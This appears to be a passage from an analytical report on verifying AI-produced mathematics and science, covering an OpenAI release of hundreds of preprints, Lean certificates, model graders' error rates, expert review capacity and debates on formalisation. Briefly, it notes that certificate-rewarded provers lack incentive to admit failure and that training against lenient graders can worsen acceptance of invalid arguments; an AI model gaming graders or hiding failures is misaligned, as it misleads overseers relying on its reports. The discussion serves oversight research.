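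The first known errors spread this way. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. None of the three had Lean code. At least one was about whether certain classes on eight-dimensional spaces come from subspaces defined by polynomial equations. Stating that in Lean requires the cycle class map, which mathlib lacks. A better library might have exposed the error before publication.

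By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. The three withdrawals are less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but that is a minimum, because few people had had time to read the papers closely. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues". Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet done all the recommended tests on many of the papers with Lean code, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

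### Fields compared

The same differences run through the rest of science:

| Field | Formal libraries | Model graders | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number theory | Good, though automorphic forms are missing from mathlib | Unclear at research level | Several lead Lean projects |
| Combinatorics | Good for finite problems, thinner for graph theory | Some far too generous | 50 new OpenAI papers to read |
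| Complex analysis | Strong in Isabelle | Some too strict about customary omissions | Plentiful for textbook arguments |
| Algebraic geometry | Thin in mathlib, much broader with Axiom Math's Stacks Project code | Unclear | Few for any one topic |
| Riemannian and symplectic geometry | Thin | Unclear | Few who also know Lean |
| Theoretical computer science | Limited, with some well-covered topics | Some miss unstated assumptions | 73 new OpenAI papers to read |
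| Theoretical physics | Small, and some theories have no exact definition | Unclear | Five reviewed the Yang–Mills proof |
| Chemistry and medicine | Scattered | Unreliable in older tests, better with strong graders and rubrics | Many, but they also need experiments |

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because a field can have thousands of researchers but only a handful who know the techniques in a particular proof, and fewer still who can also read Lean. For example, the definitions of the sporadic groups have not been checked.

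Fields with the least library coverage depend most on graders, so oversight would suffer if graders were also weakest there. The evidence doesn't show whether they are. In QEDBENCH, graders were most generous in combinatorics, which mathlib covers fairly well at research level, but the quality of the proofs also differed between subjects. FaithSieve's results by subject are inconclusive too, because the system itself uses Lean and its results therefore partly reflect the library.

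The case for a link with false rejections is stronger. Unwritten conventions cause trouble for both people writing Lean statements and graders, so a field that relies heavily on them would have both problems.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the same graders proofs from two fields, such as number theory and Riemannian geometry, matched for level and for the share that are valid. They would need about 135 invalid proofs from each field to have a good chance of distinguishing a false acceptance rate of 20 per cent from one of 35 per cent. At QEDBENCH's 45 minutes per proof, experts would spend about 200 hours on the invalid proofs alone.

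### Does training favour the fields that Lean can check?

Benchmarks clearly favour fields that mathlib covers well, since LeanEval, ArXivLean and MathAdv all leave most of what mathlib can't express out of their Lean tests. Lean's leaderboard page also gives preference to theorems with a known, publicly available proof. Developers who train provers on the results of Lean's checks face the same limit, because they can't reward a proof of something that can't be stated in Lean.

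It's less clear that models end up much better in the fields that formal libraries cover well. OpenAI's release has almost as many families in algebraic and complex geometry as in combinatorics, although the Annals team could formally state a far smaller share of recent theorems in algebraic geometry than in combinatorics. The model evidently did plenty of work outside the best-covered fields. Comparing its performance across fields would require knowing how many problems it attempted in each, since OpenAI may have given it more geometry problems. AutoformBench also found no sign that models specialise by field. DeepSeek has trained a model on prose proofs that have no formal statement.

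Well-covered fields may get better models, which would then extend those fields' libraries further, leaving other fields further behind. So far, though, AI has also built libraries where little existed, as with Banach lattices and the Stacks Project. The gap between mathematics and the experimental sciences is more likely to persist, because more Lean code won't supply the measurements those sciences lack.

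### Skill and honesty outside mathematics

A model that has learned to reason carefully about proofs might also reason carefully about drug trials. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, argue that strong general reasoning doesn't transfer to scientific argument. They tested language models on seven tasks drawn from research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. Four of the tasks have definite answers:

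| Task | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the testable claims in a grant abstract | 72.5% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Decide whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither | 82.5% | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Decide whether relevant evidence supports or refutes a claim | 76.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| Decide whether an author's reply to a reviewer agrees, disputes or does neither | 40.0% | 32.5% | 49.5% |

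The result in the second row is weaker than it looks. In that dataset, 98 per cent of the pairs have the label "neither", so a program that always gave this answer would beat Gemini. In the last row, every model did poorly, and Gemini did no better than guessing.

These results don't support such a broad conclusion. The two stronger models did well at finding claims and judging relevant evidence. A reply to a reviewer can be hard to classify even when it has little to do with whether the science is right. The other three tasks required longer texts, such as rebuttals, which the researchers scored by similarity to human-written ones, so a good rebuttal with a different argument could get a low score.

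The comparison also can't isolate transfer. To measure that, researchers would have to test one model on the same scientific arguments before and after training it on proofs. QED-Nano provides some evidence of this kind within mathematics, since it improved on problems with checkable answers after training on graded proofs, but this is weak evidence about biology.

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona's other experiment is more informative about the remedy. They gave Gemini the correct answers, had it write reasoning that led to them, and trained small Llama models on that reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, consistent reasoning and use of the source text. After this training, the model with 3 billion parameters classified authors' replies better than o3 did. Training on the task itself therefore helped a lot, but it required correct answers, and nobody may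 know those for years when a theory of a disease is new.

A prover rewarded only for producing a certificate also has no incentive to be honest about failure, because it earns zero whether it admits that it can't find a proof or submits one that it has reason to think is wrong. DeepSeekMath-V2's training did reward accurate self-assessment, but only to the extent that its verifier could recognise it. A model trained that way might also become more candid about a weak clinical trial, or it might learn only to report gaps in proofs. We can't know which without testing it on clinical research.

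### Where to send the experts

If 400 papers from the OpenAI release need a full human check, and each takes a specialist 40 hours, that is 16,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. More releases like this one would quickly use up the time reviewers have. Signal Desk, summarising a report in The Verge, says that more than three dozen mathematicians used words like "overwhelming" and "surreal", and that the work of checking falls on everyone else.

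Experts can often do more good by first reading the formal statements of certified results than by checking only results without certificates. In 40 hours, a specialist could read one uncertified paper or compare 20 short formal statements with the papers they accompany. If one uncertified paper in ten is wrong, reading one finds an average of 0.1 errors. If the formal statements miss the main theorem as often as in Buzzard's count, comparing 20 of them finds two or three mismatches. A mismatch is less serious than a false theorem, because the paper may still be right, but users would know to treat the main result as unverified. Models could help with the comparison, as they did with the Annals statements.

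Experts should first check the uncertified papers that other work depends on. A single check of the paper with the sign error could have prevented three withdrawals. Experts should also check a random sample of the papers that nobody has singled out, because checking only important or suspicious papers would tell them hardly anything about errors in the rest.

OpenAI says it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results. That money could pay reviewers, but it can't quickly produce more specialists in a small field. Young researchers probably have the most to lose from unpaid checking, since they need results of their own to get jobs.

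### AI safety research

Formal proof can check some claims in safety research, but not some of the most important ones. Lean is well suited to theorems about debate or imperfect verifiers. Moya and colleagues' theorem about monitors, for example, has exact assumptions and an exact conclusion. Formal proof is also useful in computer security, where engineers can prove that a small operating system enforces certain boundaries. A proof that a sandbox has no software flaw of a particular kind would be useful even to people who disagree about the goals of the model inside it.

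Whether a theorem applies to a real training run is an empirical question. Results like Wang's on small models and weak judges are also empirical, and other researchers can check them by rerunning the experiments. Lean can verify the statistics, but as with the drug prediction, that wouldn't show that a larger model would behave the same way.

Other claims lack an exact definition. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, uses the example of a program that outputs 1 for any picture of a cat and 0 for any picture of a dog. "Any picture of a cat" has no formal definition, although a neural network is an exact mathematical object and Lean could in principle verify its output for one particular picture. The claim "this model never deceives its users" has the same problem. Someone could define deception narrowly enough to prove a theorem, but people would have to judge whether the definition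 left out the cases they feared.

This limits the plan to have AI systems automate safety research, with certificates used to check their work. Certificates could cover much of the mathematics and some of the software. Evidence about how models behave would still have to come from experiments, and people would have to judge what to measure. If developers rewarded only certified results, they would give their systems little incentive to do research that can't be certified.

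### Should people formalise all known mathematics?

Jared Lichtman and others who want to formalise everything can point to how much faster the work has become. Quanta reports that Anthropic's system took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in the summer and can now do it in 30 hours. It also reports that Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups.

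The ternary Goldbach conjecture shows what a reader gains. It says that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013, found problems with it, and eventually produced an argument of more than 500 pages. Someone had formally verified it by 10 November 2026. The claim fits in a few lines:

```lean
import Mathlib

def TernaryGoldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, Odd n → 5 < n →
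    ∃ p q r : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ r.Prime ∧ p + q + r = n
```

Anyone who can read this and rerun the proof no longer has to either trust a few specialists or spend months on the 500 pages. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) similarly argues that Lean spares researchers much repeated manual checking.

A sceptic can reply that all 96 errors were minor and correctable, so human review had already reached the right theorem. The amount of mathematics formalised can also be misleading. Quanta describes Meta's formalisation of 26 textbooks as "riddled with errors". Even a complete library of known mathematics would lack the definitions introduced in next year's papers, though it would supply most of what they build on.

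On balance the case for formalising mathematics broadly is strong, provided that people review the central definitions.

### Does a certificate give a reader knowledge?

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts theorems that Lean has verified, but he argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing them is basically an appeal to authority. In his view, a mathematician knows a result only after studying it and being personally convinced.

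Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses three times, fail, and begin to see why it can't happen. A certificate for the same fact wouldn't change how the reader pictures circles. Friedman also cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean can fill the sceptic's role, but then the person hasn't taken part in the dialogue.

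In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against the movement to verify programs formally, on the grounds that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution". They think large numbers of unread papers will use up the limited attention people have for separating good results from bad ones.

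Mathematicians relied on authority long before Lean, though. They routinely cited the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof, according to Quanta, no human had fully understood. Nesterov calls the idea that mathematical proof is absolute "a convenient lie", because as far as he knows nobody has ever submitted a paper written strictly in the formal system that defines a proof. A certificate is also an unusual kind of authority, because a sceptic can run the proof through another kernel, written by different people, without asking for anyone's opinion.

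Friedman and his critics are partly talking about different goals. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true can rely on a certificate and a careful reading of its statement. A mathematician who wants to extend the proof needs its ideas, which may be hard to find in a million lines of Lean. DeMillo and Lipton's point about attention is strongest for papers without certificates, because someone has to read them just to find out whether they are right. People can put off reading a paper with a certificate until they want to understand the result.

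### Will informal oversight carry most science?

One can argue that oversight of scientific AI should consist mainly of experiments, replication and expert review, with AI graders helping to sort the work. Disputes in medicine or ecology are usually about measurements, causes and whether a model fits, and seldom about whether the algebra is valid. For instance, money spent on formalising an estimate of the number of fish in a lake might do more good if it paid for a better survey.

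That is probably right about most of the important decisions, but formal checks still matter outside mathematics. Model graders still pass many invalid arguments, and training against them can make this worse, so it helps to leave them as little to judge as possible. Scientific work also contains a lot of code, algebra and statistics, which programs can check more reliably than a tired reviewer can. A person may then need to read only a page of assumptions and conclusions, as in Medvedev and colleagues' experiment, and a biologist can spend an afternoon checking that page.
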